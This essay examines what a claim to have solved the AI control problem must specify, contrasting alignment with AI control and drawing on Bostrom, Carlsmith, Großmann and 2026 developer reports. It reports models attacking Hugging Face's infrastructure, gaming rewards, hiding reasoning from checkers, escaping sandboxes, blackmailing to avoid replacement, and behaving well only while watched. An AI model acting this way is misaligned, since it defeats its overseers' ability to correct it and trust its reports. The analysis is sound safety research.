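# What counts as having solved the AI control problem, and whether partial solutions exist

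## The control problem and the two meanings of "control"

The AI control problem is how to build and use very capable artificial intelligence without it acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct. This failure, called loss of control, happens when AI systems gain power in ways nobody intended and humans can no longer correct them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how the people behind a superintelligence, a machine that surpasses humans in general intelligence, can make sure that it furthers their goals and does not harm them.

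Economists have long studied a milder version of this question, in which an employer appoints someone to act on the employer's behalf and the employee may have different goals. Background checks, audits and supervision deal with that tolerably well among humans. In the control problem, a machine takes the employee's place. Engineers test most technologies in the laboratory, release them to a few users and stop if something goes wrong, but Bostrom thought this approach would fail with such a machine. A machine that can plan, and whose goals differ from its makers', has a reason to behave well while it is weak, since good behaviour gets it released. He called the change in its behaviour once it is strong the "treacherous turn". If he is right, a safe system and a dangerous one could both pass testing, so a clean record is weak evidence that a system is safe. Bostrom concluded that developers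 need a working method of control before any system becomes superintelligent, and that the method has to succeed on the first system that does.

Some readers found this overwrought. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, saw it as an ordinary engineering matter. He said that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted, and that if one ever did, the creators would change its algorithms. The first claim is no longer true. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026, models in internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kelly's main point, that people will fix what they dislike, holds as long as they notice the fault and still have the power to fix it, but Bostrom's argument puts both conditions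 in doubt.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom divided the possible answers into capability control methods, which limit what a system can do, and motivation selection methods, which shape its goals.

The first family has four methods, including boxing, stunting and tripwires. Boxing confines the system to an environment from which it can affect the world only through a few channels. It suits almost any design, but a tighter box makes the system less useful, and the system could still escape through the people who read its output. Stunting gives the system slower hardware, less memory or less information. A system stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is just ordinary software. Tripwires are diagnostic tests that shut the system down at signs of danger. Bostrom valued them during development but doubted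 that they would contain a full superintelligence.

Incentive methods, the remaining kind, make cooperation serve the machine's own goals. Bostrom gives a numerical example. Suppose a machine cares only about receiving certain secret codes, which its makers hand over one at a time and can destroy. The first code gives it 99% of the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next code and cooperating carries less than 1%, rebellion can bring at most about 98% of the remaining satisfaction, while steady cooperation brings about 99%, so the machine cooperates. The scheme works only if the machine trusts its makers to hand over the codes and the makers can tell whether its work is good for them, and neither is safe to assume. It also depends on the other family of methods, since somebody first has to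 make the machine want the codes.

Motivation selection also includes four methods. Direct specification means writing down the goals or rules. Domesticity means giving the system only modest goals of narrow scope. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure by which the system works out the right values. Augmentation means starting from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. All four are hard to do, but Bostrom gave most of the capability methods only a supporting role, as extra protection during development.

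### How "control" came to mean two things

The computer scientist Stuart Russell used "control" in the same broad sense in *Human Compatible* (2019), whose subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, he illustrates the danger with gorillas. Their ancestors accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

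Russell's answer belongs almost entirely to the second family. He proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person may have information about human preferences that the machine lacks. His 2019 book about "control" could therefore be mostly about what objectives machines should have, which was not an odd use of the word at the time.

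The second family was by then becoming known as alignment. Bostrom called its central difficulty the value-loading problem. *AI control problem* (2020), a general overview, lists two major approaches: "alignment", which fits an AI's goals to human values, and "capability control". The meaning of alignment became somewhat looser as the term spread from philosophers to companies with products. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) uses it to mean that AI systems do what humans ask of them. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment, in which a system tries to accomplish the task before it, from value alignment, in which it holds to a set of principles even when instructions are unclear or the situation is strange. On either reading, aligning a system means shaping its own motivations so that it behaves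 as intended.

The meaning of "control", meanwhile, narrowed. About a decade after Bostrom's book, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that AI companies should make sure their safety measures prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the AIs are misaligned and deliberately try to subvert those measures. Researchers now use "AI control" for work of this kind, which limits and monitors what a system can do to prevent harm even if its motivations are bad. It descends from Bostrom's capability control, and the researcher Joe Carlsmith's *Option control* draws a similar line between an AI's motivations and its options. Developers now make this division too. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed monitoring, alignment and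 containment as separate safeguards that the company was strengthening.

A company that announces "We have solved control" could therefore mean two very different things. In the older sense, it has found some way to build very capable AI that will not act against the company's intentions in ways the company cannot correct, which presumably includes knowing a good deal about its systems' goals. In the narrower sense, it claims only that its restrictions and monitoring are good enough to prevent serious harm. Its systems might be hostile, and it may not know what their goals are. Someone who hears the first claim when the company meant the second might reasonably ask for a copy of the model, and would get it without the safeguards that made it safe.

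"Control problem" keeps the older sense in what follows, and "AI control" has the narrower one.

### How developers make and watch a frontier model

How developers make frontier models, the most capable models of their time, helps explain why the second family has proved so hard. A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.

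In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next fragment, and the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice, helpful or malicious. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it in much the same way on a much smaller set of examples that show the desired behaviour.

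The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program that checks whether code runs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Vox describes as a very common method, hired workers judge the model's answers, and a model of their preferences then supplies the scores. AI systems now usually grade conduct, and according to Pachocki they compare a model's actions with a written specification or "constitution". The training setup consists of the base model, the data, the reward signals, the order of the stages and the network's architecture.

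Developers don't write a goal into an AI. They supply examples and scores, then find out what they have made. AI is "grown more than designed", in Pachocki's words, and the essay describes how the two main ways of growing an aligned one can fail. The first, rewarding good conduct during reinforcement learning, works well in the average case but depends on training having covered the right situations. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against manipulating people, but did other things that were out of scope and against the spirit of what training had taught them elsewhere. The second is to build good character from well-chosen pretraining data. That character can give way when the developer later trains the model hard on very difficult objectives and it learns to bend its well-meaning reasoning to fit the goal. A researcher whom Fortune quoted in September 2026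 said the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Since training gives no guarantee, developers also monitor their AI systems. A monitor is a person or an AI system that reviews another AI system's behaviour and can raise an alarm or stop it. AiNews reports that OpenAI uses one of its models to review the company's internal coding agents, which can access internal systems and inspect safeguards. A monitor does not change the model it watches, so any safety it adds lasts only while it is running and somebody acts on its alarms.

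For that reason it matters who holds the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Many developers keep them private and let customers use the model over the internet, so every request passes through the developer's computers and any monitors there. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, without a monitor. They can also retrain it, which may undo whatever alignment it had.

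### One developer with a solution, and the rest

In late 2026 the leading developers do not describe the problem as solved. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour in its own models. In an accompanying statement, quoted by The Tribune, the company said it did not believe that the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to responsibly keep scaling, or training models with ever more computing power, at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki had written almost the same sentence ten days earlier as a personal view. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared that their companies' strongest unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Their main worries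 were that reinforcement learning teaches advanced models to game their rewards and get around safeguards, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, in some cases with deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human checkers. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models, an unreleased version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous problems in mathematics. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. The Axios report relies on unnamed people, but its main point is close to what OpenAI had already said publicly.

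In OpenAI's wording, "solved" is a matter of degree, and the degree needed depends on how fast the industry intends to move. The first solution may well be good enough for only some systems and uses. One company will probably have it before the others. Here, "the solving developer" means that company, and "an adopter" means any other developer to which it offers the solution. The other companies will have kept building in the meantime. The researcher in Fortune said companies do this because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

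Bostrom, who wrote at length about races between developers, raised the problem this creates when discussing stunting. A radically weakened AI is safe, but some other system will still set off the dangerous growth in machine intelligence, perhaps a little later. *Superintelligence 13* extends the point to boxing and tripwires. They stall a superintelligence without giving anyone the full use of it, so an unconstrained system overtakes the contained one as soon as somebody else is less careful. But the guide adds that a contained AI might be nearly as useful as an aligned one in the right hands, or might at least help its owners reach a more stable situation.

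How much the developer that solves the problem can do about other developers depends a good deal on what kind of solution it has. If it has a method for making any model trustworthy, it could, in principle, give that method to them. If it has only strong safeguards around a useful and possibly hostile system, it has much less to share, and an adopter would need safeguards of its own.

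## What a claim to have solved the problem has to specify

In early 2026 several AI safety researchers said that alignment was proving easier than they had feared, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* collected their views. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit a job in the field because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was more optimistic than ever but still titled an essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His colleague Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned".

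The titles suggest more disagreement than there is. Hubinger thinks well of existing models but considers the problem of overseeing systems smarter than people unsolved. A claim to have solved the control problem means little unless it specifies six things: the harm the solution prevents, the range of capability it covers, the training setups it covers, the conditions of use, the cost, and the chance of failure the developer accepts.

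### The six things to name

A claim to have solved the control problem has to name the harm it covers, because a model can be safe in one respect and unsafe in another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), distinguishes four areas of risk. In misuse, a user gets the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms the system causes unknowingly. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The plan addresses only misuse and misalignment, and only harms big enough to damage humanity significantly.

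A single model can do well in one of these areas and badly in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a public report on the model's tests, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Some people would still call such a model aligned. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people often disagree about what they are trying to align, and describes one view on which an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out its users' tasks. On that view, a model could be aligned even if it helped a user commit burglary.

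The DeepMind plan also sets a limit on capability. It covers systems up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. Shah and colleagues justify this by assuming that capabilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, developers can test their methods as they go, and the methods don't have to withstand arbitrarily capable systems. Leike's optimism has a similar limit. In January 2026, he wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. Once they can't, he expects the work to resemble raising the score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. By November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*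 (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had completed, largely on its own, a black-hole calculation that had been too laborious for physicists to finish. Researchers may not be able to understand what their models produce for much longer, at least in some fields.

The DeepMind plan covers a wide class of training setups, those in which foundation models (the large general-purpose networks behind current AI products) learn by gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of weights). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a much narrower claim, that the "specific training processes" behind the models it covers are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. Another company's training process would need a separate argument, and Anthropic's next one might too.

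The same weights can be safe to offer under one set of safeguards and access rules but not under another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. So "Fable is safe to release" is a claim about the model together with its safeguards.

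The burden a solution places on developers, known as the alignment tax, matters because other developers may decline a solution that slows them down or makes their products worse. Some burden is tolerable. Carlsmith's 2024 notes on solving the alignment problem allow for AIs that run 10% slower, or for some delay.

Developers tend to state the accepted chance of failure in words. The headings of Anthropic's risk report range from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely", so readers have to guess the numbers, which matter a lot. Stuart Russell, quoted by Transformer, said in December 2025 that companies would have to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from technologies like nuclear reactors. It also matters whether the chance is per use, per model or per year. At a billion uses a day, one serious failure per million uses comes to a thousand serious failures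 a day.

For comparison, here is a claim with most of the blanks filled in. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, represent what people want from a system as a large population of specific requirements. Each requirement consists of a way of scoring the system's behaviour, a set of situations in which to score it, and a limit on the average loss, or badness, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator fixes the model, draws n requirements at random, tries the model in k fresh situations for each one, and accepts it only if it passes every time. Suppose the evaluator wants to know that the model exceeds the limit by more than a margin γ on at most a fraction ε of all requirements, and will tolerate a chance δ of accepting a model that is worse than this. Then it is enough to take, rounding up,

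n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε  and  k = ln 2 / (2γ²).

With ε at 1%, γ at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the evaluator needs 600 requirements and 35 situations for each, or 21,000 trials. Lowering ε to one in a million would take about six million requirements. The result applies to one fixed model, so a developer who uses the results to choose or change the model has to test again with fresh samples or correct for the selection. It also depends on the requirements being the right ones, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list as an open problem. Even with these limits, a reader can see exactly what the evaluator is promising, which isn't possible when the claim is only that the problem is "solved".

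### One system, a class of systems, or any system

Two developers could fill in all six blanks and still be making different kinds of claim. Write m(s) for the result of applying a method m to a system s, where s may be a finished model or a training setup that somebody is about to run. The possibilities are:

- **Single-system claim:** there is a system that is safe. ∃s Safe(s)
- **Class claim:** there is a method that makes every system in a stated class C safe. ∃m ∀s∈C Safe(m(s))
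- **Universal claim:** there is a method that makes any system safe. ∃m ∀s Safe(m(s))

A single-system claim doesn't imply a class claim, because a developer can end up with a safe model without knowing what made it safe. Training involves many choices, and some have unexpected effects. Leike reports that Anthropic found a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. When the company removed it, the model became less aware of tests and less misaligned. If the dataset had never been included, Anthropic would have had a better model from the start without knowing why. A developer could also train ten models and release the one that passes its tests. It would then have one apparently good model and a way to find more, but that method would be only as reliable as the tests.

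Leike also has evidence for a modest class claim. In tests, earlier models would take harmful actions as agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. To stop this, Anthropic created some training examples, reinforcement learning tasks and synthetic data for the reward model. In its measurements, the behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there in later models. Success on several models in a row is the right kind of evidence for a class claim, but this class includes only one developer's models from late 2025, on tests for one type of misconduct.

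A claim about one class of systems also does not imply a claim about all systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Suppose a program, called the judge, can decide whether any output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge checks an AI model's outputs, and the combined system returns a harmless default answer whenever the judge rejects the model's output, the system will never return anything the judge rejects, whatever the model is like. This works for every model that is sure to finish its computation, including ordinary feed-forward neural networks, which perform a fixed number of operations. It does not extend to arbitrary programs, because one that runs forever may never produce an output to check. Melo and colleagues also prove that no procedure can tell, for an arbitrary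 AI program, whether it will always satisfy the judge. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves a related limit for highly expressive AGI.

These theorems are about checking systems, so they don't rule out a method that makes any system safe. Switching the system off is one such method, but it also makes the system useless. A claim to make every system safe is therefore trivial unless it specifies how useful the systems must remain. Even the judge has drawbacks, because it has to run every time and its default answers make the system less accurate. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part.

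### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) defines a solution using two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control so extreme that AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Benefits means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases. This goal requires only access, so it is met even if people could use the AI to cure cancer but choose not to. An actor solves the problem if it achieves both goals, builds superintelligent AI agents, and becomes able to draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely.

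People can also prevent failure without solving the problem. They avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and they might still get most of the benefits from weaker or narrower systems. They handle it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for a few tasks, such as mathematics, or only in very restrictive environments. They can also give up the main benefits for safety, which Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure" and would accept if necessary.

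By the six-part test, this definition is clear about the harm and about capability, where it starts at the least powerful system that is vastly better than humans across the board. It is loose about cost and specifies no training setup or probability. His 2024 notes, which divide a safety goal into similar components, add that strictly speaking the system only has to be safe, and nobody has to verify that it is. That is a reasonable account of success, but an adopter needs some evidence to decide whether to trust the solution. The definition is also a single-system claim, since it asks for some superintelligent agents that are safe to use and doesn't require a method that works on anyone else's.

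Carlsmith separates his definition from several stricter standards. Safety at all scales requires being able to scale safely to the most powerful agents that physics and technology allow. Fully competitive safety requires doing so while keeping up with even extremely incautious rivals, which leaves room for almost no alignment tax. Permanent safety requires the world to be secure against loss of control forever. Complete alignment requires superintelligent AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone needs to meet these standards in advance. The first safe superintelligences could help make the next ones safe, and if their best efforts found no safe way to continue, humans alone would hardly have done better. Complete alignment seems essential mainly to people who assume that nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence,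 and he doesn't assume this.

An actor can solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense too late to help anyone else. The definition requires that one actor gain safe access to the main benefits before a loss of control has occurred, and it doesn't cover what happens afterward. Carlsmith himself notes that a rogue AI may already be loose, that the successful actor may have too little power compared with more reckless ones, or that its solution may not scale fast enough to compete in a race that is still going on. He also says that Safety already requires an approach competitive enough to prevent a loss of control, which is consistent with these possibilities only if the requirement ends at the moment of success.

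He stops there because he wants to keep the technical task of aligning a superintelligence separate from the question of what to do with it, and because he finds some ways of stabilising the world, such as heavy top-down control, frightening in themselves. At least somebody would have superintelligent help by then, but the other developers would be no safer until that help reached them.

One reader of the 2024 notes thought the definition was too broad in another way. The reader argued that developers haven't solved alignment if they get good work out of a superintelligence only by restricting it intensely, and proposed adding the condition that the restrictions not be far harsher than those people now find acceptable to impose on humans. Carlsmith replied that in real life good behaviour nearly always comes from a mixture of motives and limited options, in people as well as machines, and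 that older writing on alignment was wrong to treat limiting an AI's options as hopeless. He doubted that the human standard was the right one, since AIs might have no moral claims on anyone, or quite different ones. But he admitted that it was "a bit weird" to call the problem solved when the AIs are like prisoners who would kill their keepers at the first good opportunity, and wondered whether to describe his subject as the existential risk from power-seeking AI.

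Carlsmith's definition seems to describe a solution to the control problem in the old, broad sense, with alignment as one way to reach it. The 2025 essay is deliberately open about the AI's motives. That makes sense if the goal is to survive and benefit from AI, but it leaves "solved" as ambiguous as "control".

### Großmann's case against solving alignment at all

Gerrit Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, thinks the idea of a solution is a mistake. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues this in three steps, and each step after the first accepts for the sake of argument what the previous one denied.

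A claim to have solved the control problem first has to specify which values the AI should be aligned with. People's values differ, conflict and change over time, and AI systems may help to change them, for instance by getting people used to machines that act on their own. Identifying misalignment by its bad results instead would make almost any disaster count as misalignment. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. It did what people wanted by the standards of the time, but if transformers later caused great harm, judging by results would make it misaligned in retrospect. So somebody has to choose the values beforehand, although people don't agree on them.

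Großmann argues that even with a target specified, nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will hit it in open-ended real-world use. Checking runs into computational limits, monitors miss things, and training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Making failures rare isn't a complete answer, because rare failures add up over millions of uses and can spread when systems copy themselves or influence one another.

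Finally, even if every individual system is aligned, the whole may not be safe. Großmann cites an experiment in which Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of several agents, all built on models that had learned to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but worse on ethical criteria. Feedback can also do damage. If a police force uses a program that assigns patrols based on recorded crime, the officers sent to an area will record more crime there, and the program will send still more officers. On this view, alignment has to be established again at every level, from the single model to the group to society.

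This argument is strong against a universal claim, and against claims of permanent safety or complete alignment. It is a fair answer to anyone who expects the problem to be over one day. As an example of that way of thinking, Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until alignment "has been solved".

The argument is much weaker against narrow claims. Disagreement about values is a serious difficulty for "aligned with human values", but hardly for "won't copy its own weights off the company's servers", which people can agree on without settling any ethics. Similarly, Carlsmith says that typical cases of loss of control would be so flagrant that nearly everyone involved could see something had gone horribly wrong. Großmann concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, for instance by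 limiting an agent to approved actions, that the theorems about verification concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to check, and that many applications can do without perfect behaviour. These concessions allow for a class claim with its six blanks filled in, though some people would deny that anything so limited is a solution.

A developer who claims to have solved the control problem should pay more attention to whether individually aligned systems are also aligned as a group, even though the evidence on this is thin. Großmann acknowledges that none of the experiments on groups shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Still, if many adopters use the same method, their systems will meet in markets and on networks where nobody tested them together, so the conditions of use should include which other systems a model will deal with.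 Großmann also anticipates the reply that alignment is only supposed to prevent catastrophes, and answers that nobody can identify all the catastrophic risks in advance. That is a good reason to doubt a developer's claim that society is safe, but a weaker reason to doubt a claim that its model won't do a particular thing.

### One well-behaved model and three claims

A developer with one well-behaved model might announce that it has solved the problem. Anthropic has made no such announcement, but its tests provide realistic numbers for such a case. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

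| Model | Share of scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With Mythos 5.2 as the well-behaved model, the test supports roughly the single-system claim that this model breaks the rules about 3% of the time in a weak sandbox, on tasks that mostly reward escape. That is more than 50 scenarios, so whether it counts as "safe" depends on the chance of failure one accepts and on how bad an escape would be. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, relying also on other evidence, including outside testing and monitoring during training. Mythos 5.2 and its twin Fable 5.2 voiced suspicions of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test,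 3% underestimates how often it would break the rules in ordinary use.

For a class claim, the other rows matter more. The company may well have learned something it can repeat, since its newest models from three product lines all score low. But the models come from one developer and probably share much of their data and training practice, and the developer was free to keep adjusting until the numbers came down. To support the class claim, the company would have to write down its method, state which training setups it covers, apply it to new training runs that played no part in developing it, and run new tests on the results. If someone else followed the same instructions with a different base model and also got 3%, that would be much better evidence than another Claude model with a low score.

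Developers often make a weaker claim that fits none of the three forms. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released. In the same list of findings, Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, and that its skill in software and cybersecurity made it better able to work around restrictions. Anthropic's claim only compares the model with earlier ones, and a more capable model can be better aligned than its predecessors and still be more dangerous.

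The universal claim, that a method works for any system, fails. Leike writes that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that is just as smart and as good at acting on its own. A universal method would have to make that version safe, as well as models whose makers keep their training data secret and successors far stronger than any model in the table. The good behaviour of Mythos 5.2 is no evidence that such a method exists.

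## Alignment and AI control as different achievements

Even the evil version of Claude that Leike described might be safe to use for some tasks, if Anthropic restricted and watched it closely enough. The company would then have achieved AI control without alignment.

Alignment shapes what an AI system is motivated to do, while AI control limits what it can do. A developer can achieve either without the other, though in practice safety usually depends on some of both.

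### How motives and options combine

Carlsmith calls shaping an AI's motivations "motivation control" and shaping its options "option control". An AI's options depend on its abilities and surroundings, so a developer can change them by leaving out a skill, blocking access to a network or having a monitor check what the AI does. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith also counts it as option control to make good behaviour more rewarding for the AI. Option control is therefore somewhat broader than AI control, which covers only limiting and monitoring the AI.

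Carlsmith shows how the two work together with the example of an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She believes she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition), how much she dreads failing (failure aversion) and how content she is with her ordinary working life (satisfaction). An AI faces the same kind of choice when it considers going rogue, which means seeking power in ways its developers did not intend.

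Carlsmith sets this out in words and diagrams, but it also fits in a rough formula. The employee steals if

pA − (1 − p)F − I > S,

where p is the chance of success as she sees it, A is her ambition, F her failure aversion, I her inhibition and S her satisfaction.

Suppose that A is 10, F is 12 and S is 1, in arbitrary units. If she has no scruples (I is 0), she steals when her chance of success exceeds about 59%. If I is 5, she steals only when it exceeds about 82%. If I is 10, she won't steal even when she is certain to succeed.

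Now suppose the company's security leaves a thief a 70% chance of succeeding. That security and moderate scruples (I = 5) together prevent the theft, though neither is enough alone. The security wouldn't deter an employee without scruples, and moderate scruples wouldn't stop an employee who was sure of getting away with it.

Carlsmith attributes most good behaviour to a mixture of motives and limited options. Societies make crime difficult, and they also teach children that it is wrong. He thinks people writing about AI have focused too much on the extremes, where either a system is trustworthy with any amount of power or the restrictions hold however bad its motives are, and too little on the combinations in between.

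The combination stops working if an AI can take over easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success is then close to 1, so the risk of failure hardly deters it. It can also choose a route that few of its scruples forbid, which makes I small. Its decision then depends only on whether A is greater than S, that is, whether it would rather have the power than its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks a superintelligence could plausibly end up in this position, especially if progress is fast, and that people should try to prevent this.

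Motivation control is hard for a different reason. Nobody can directly test how an AI would use a chance to take over without giving it one, and if it took the chance there would be no second attempt. Carlsmith divides motivation control into four parts, and this problem affects the third. First, the AI has to follow instructions in situations where a failure would be safe. Second, it must not be faking this to mislead its testers. Third, it has to keep following instructions when it has a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm. Fourth, the instructions have to rule that harm out. He is fairly optimistic about the wording of the instructions, since most reasonable ones plainly forbid sabotage or killing people.

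Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He doesn't consider it hopeless, because people manage something similar with one another. He is confident, for example, that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity to do so. But even in a safe test, developers often can't judge whether an AI has behaved well, and they understand little of what goes on inside it.

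### Four cases

An aligned system with no restrictions is safe as long as its motives lead it to behave well. They need to do so only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, but without restrictions there may be many of those. Carlsmith points out that people don't trust one another to stay decent with unlimited power, and asks "who among us is worthy of such trust?" Even a system with excellent motives can make mistakes, and a restriction that stops a hostile system from deleting a database will also stop a well-meaning one from deleting it by accident.

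InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, think even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. Altman and Brockman don't settle who would enforce the limits. They seem right that alignment doesn't by itself keep people in charge, because developers who can't follow what a system is doing won't know when to correct it, even if it accepts every correction they make.

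A misaligned system can also be safe if the restrictions on it are tight enough, and it may still do useful work. The developer then has AI control without alignment, and the system is safe only as long as the restrictions last. Safety doesn't guarantee usefulness, because a system that can't do damage may still do poor work on purpose. In the discussion of John Wentworth's essay *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research counts getting good research out of a hostile AI as part of AI control, but adds that researchers had mostly studied how to prevent catastrophes, which is technically simpler. A developer that says it can safely use a misaligned system should therefore say whether it has shown that the work is good.

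It is harder to recognise a system that behaves well only because it expects to be caught if it misbehaves. Such a system resembles the employee with no scruples and less than a 59% chance of success. She may work honestly for years, and her record will look just like that of a colleague who would never steal. But if she learns that the auditors have stopped checking, she will steal and the colleague won't. The system's good behaviour is likewise an achievement of AI control, but the developer may easily mistake it for alignment. The mistake is most dangerous when the developer relaxes its monitoring because the record is clean. If the system then misbehaves, that is a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it doesn't require the system to become any stronger.

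A developer can also give such a system better reasons to cooperate, by raising S instead of lowering p. Carlsmith suggests offering it computing power, more freedom or help with whatever it asks for, in return for admitting to bad motives or reporting them in other AIs. The developer doesn't have to know exactly what the system wants, since resources are useful for many different goals. As with Bostrom's secret codes, the system has to trust the offer, and developers make that harder whenever they give AIs false information in tests. Carlsmith is most hopeful about such deals with weaker AIs, since a system that can easily take control can get the reward without a deal.

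Finally, an aligned system can do harm because its owner wants it to. Suppose a government has a model that follows instructions faithfully, and tells it to track down the government's critics. The model isn't going rogue, because its motives are what the government intended. AI control doesn't protect the critics, since the government sets the restrictions and receives the monitors' alarms. The control problem, as defined at the outset, doesn't arise here, because the government has kept control of the model and is using that control to harm others.

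How far alignment helps in this case depends on whose intentions the model is aligned with. A developer might train a model to follow certain principles no matter who gives the orders, which is close to what Pachocki calls value alignment. That model might refuse a bad owner's orders, but an owner who has the weights can try to train the refusal away. A model that overrules its owner on ethical grounds is also harder to correct if its ethics turn out to be wrong. Protection against a bad owner has to come largely from other people with some power over that owner, and neither alignment nor AI control provides such people.

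### Whether AI control is a partial solution

Researchers disagree about whether a developer with AI control but no alignment has solved part of the problem or merely put it off. The best argument that this is a partial solution is that AI control doesn't require anyone to know an AI's goals. The developer assumes the worst and asks whether its restrictions would still hold. It can test this fairly directly by having people and other AIs try as hard as they can to defeat the restrictions. Carlsmith warns that a failed attempt isn't conclusive, because the AI might find a way that the testers missed. Still, developers can often run such tests safely, unlike tests that give an AI a real chance to take over. Redwood Research argued in 2024 that developers could meet its standard for control with the first AIs powerful enough to be transformative, without any fundamental research breakthrough.

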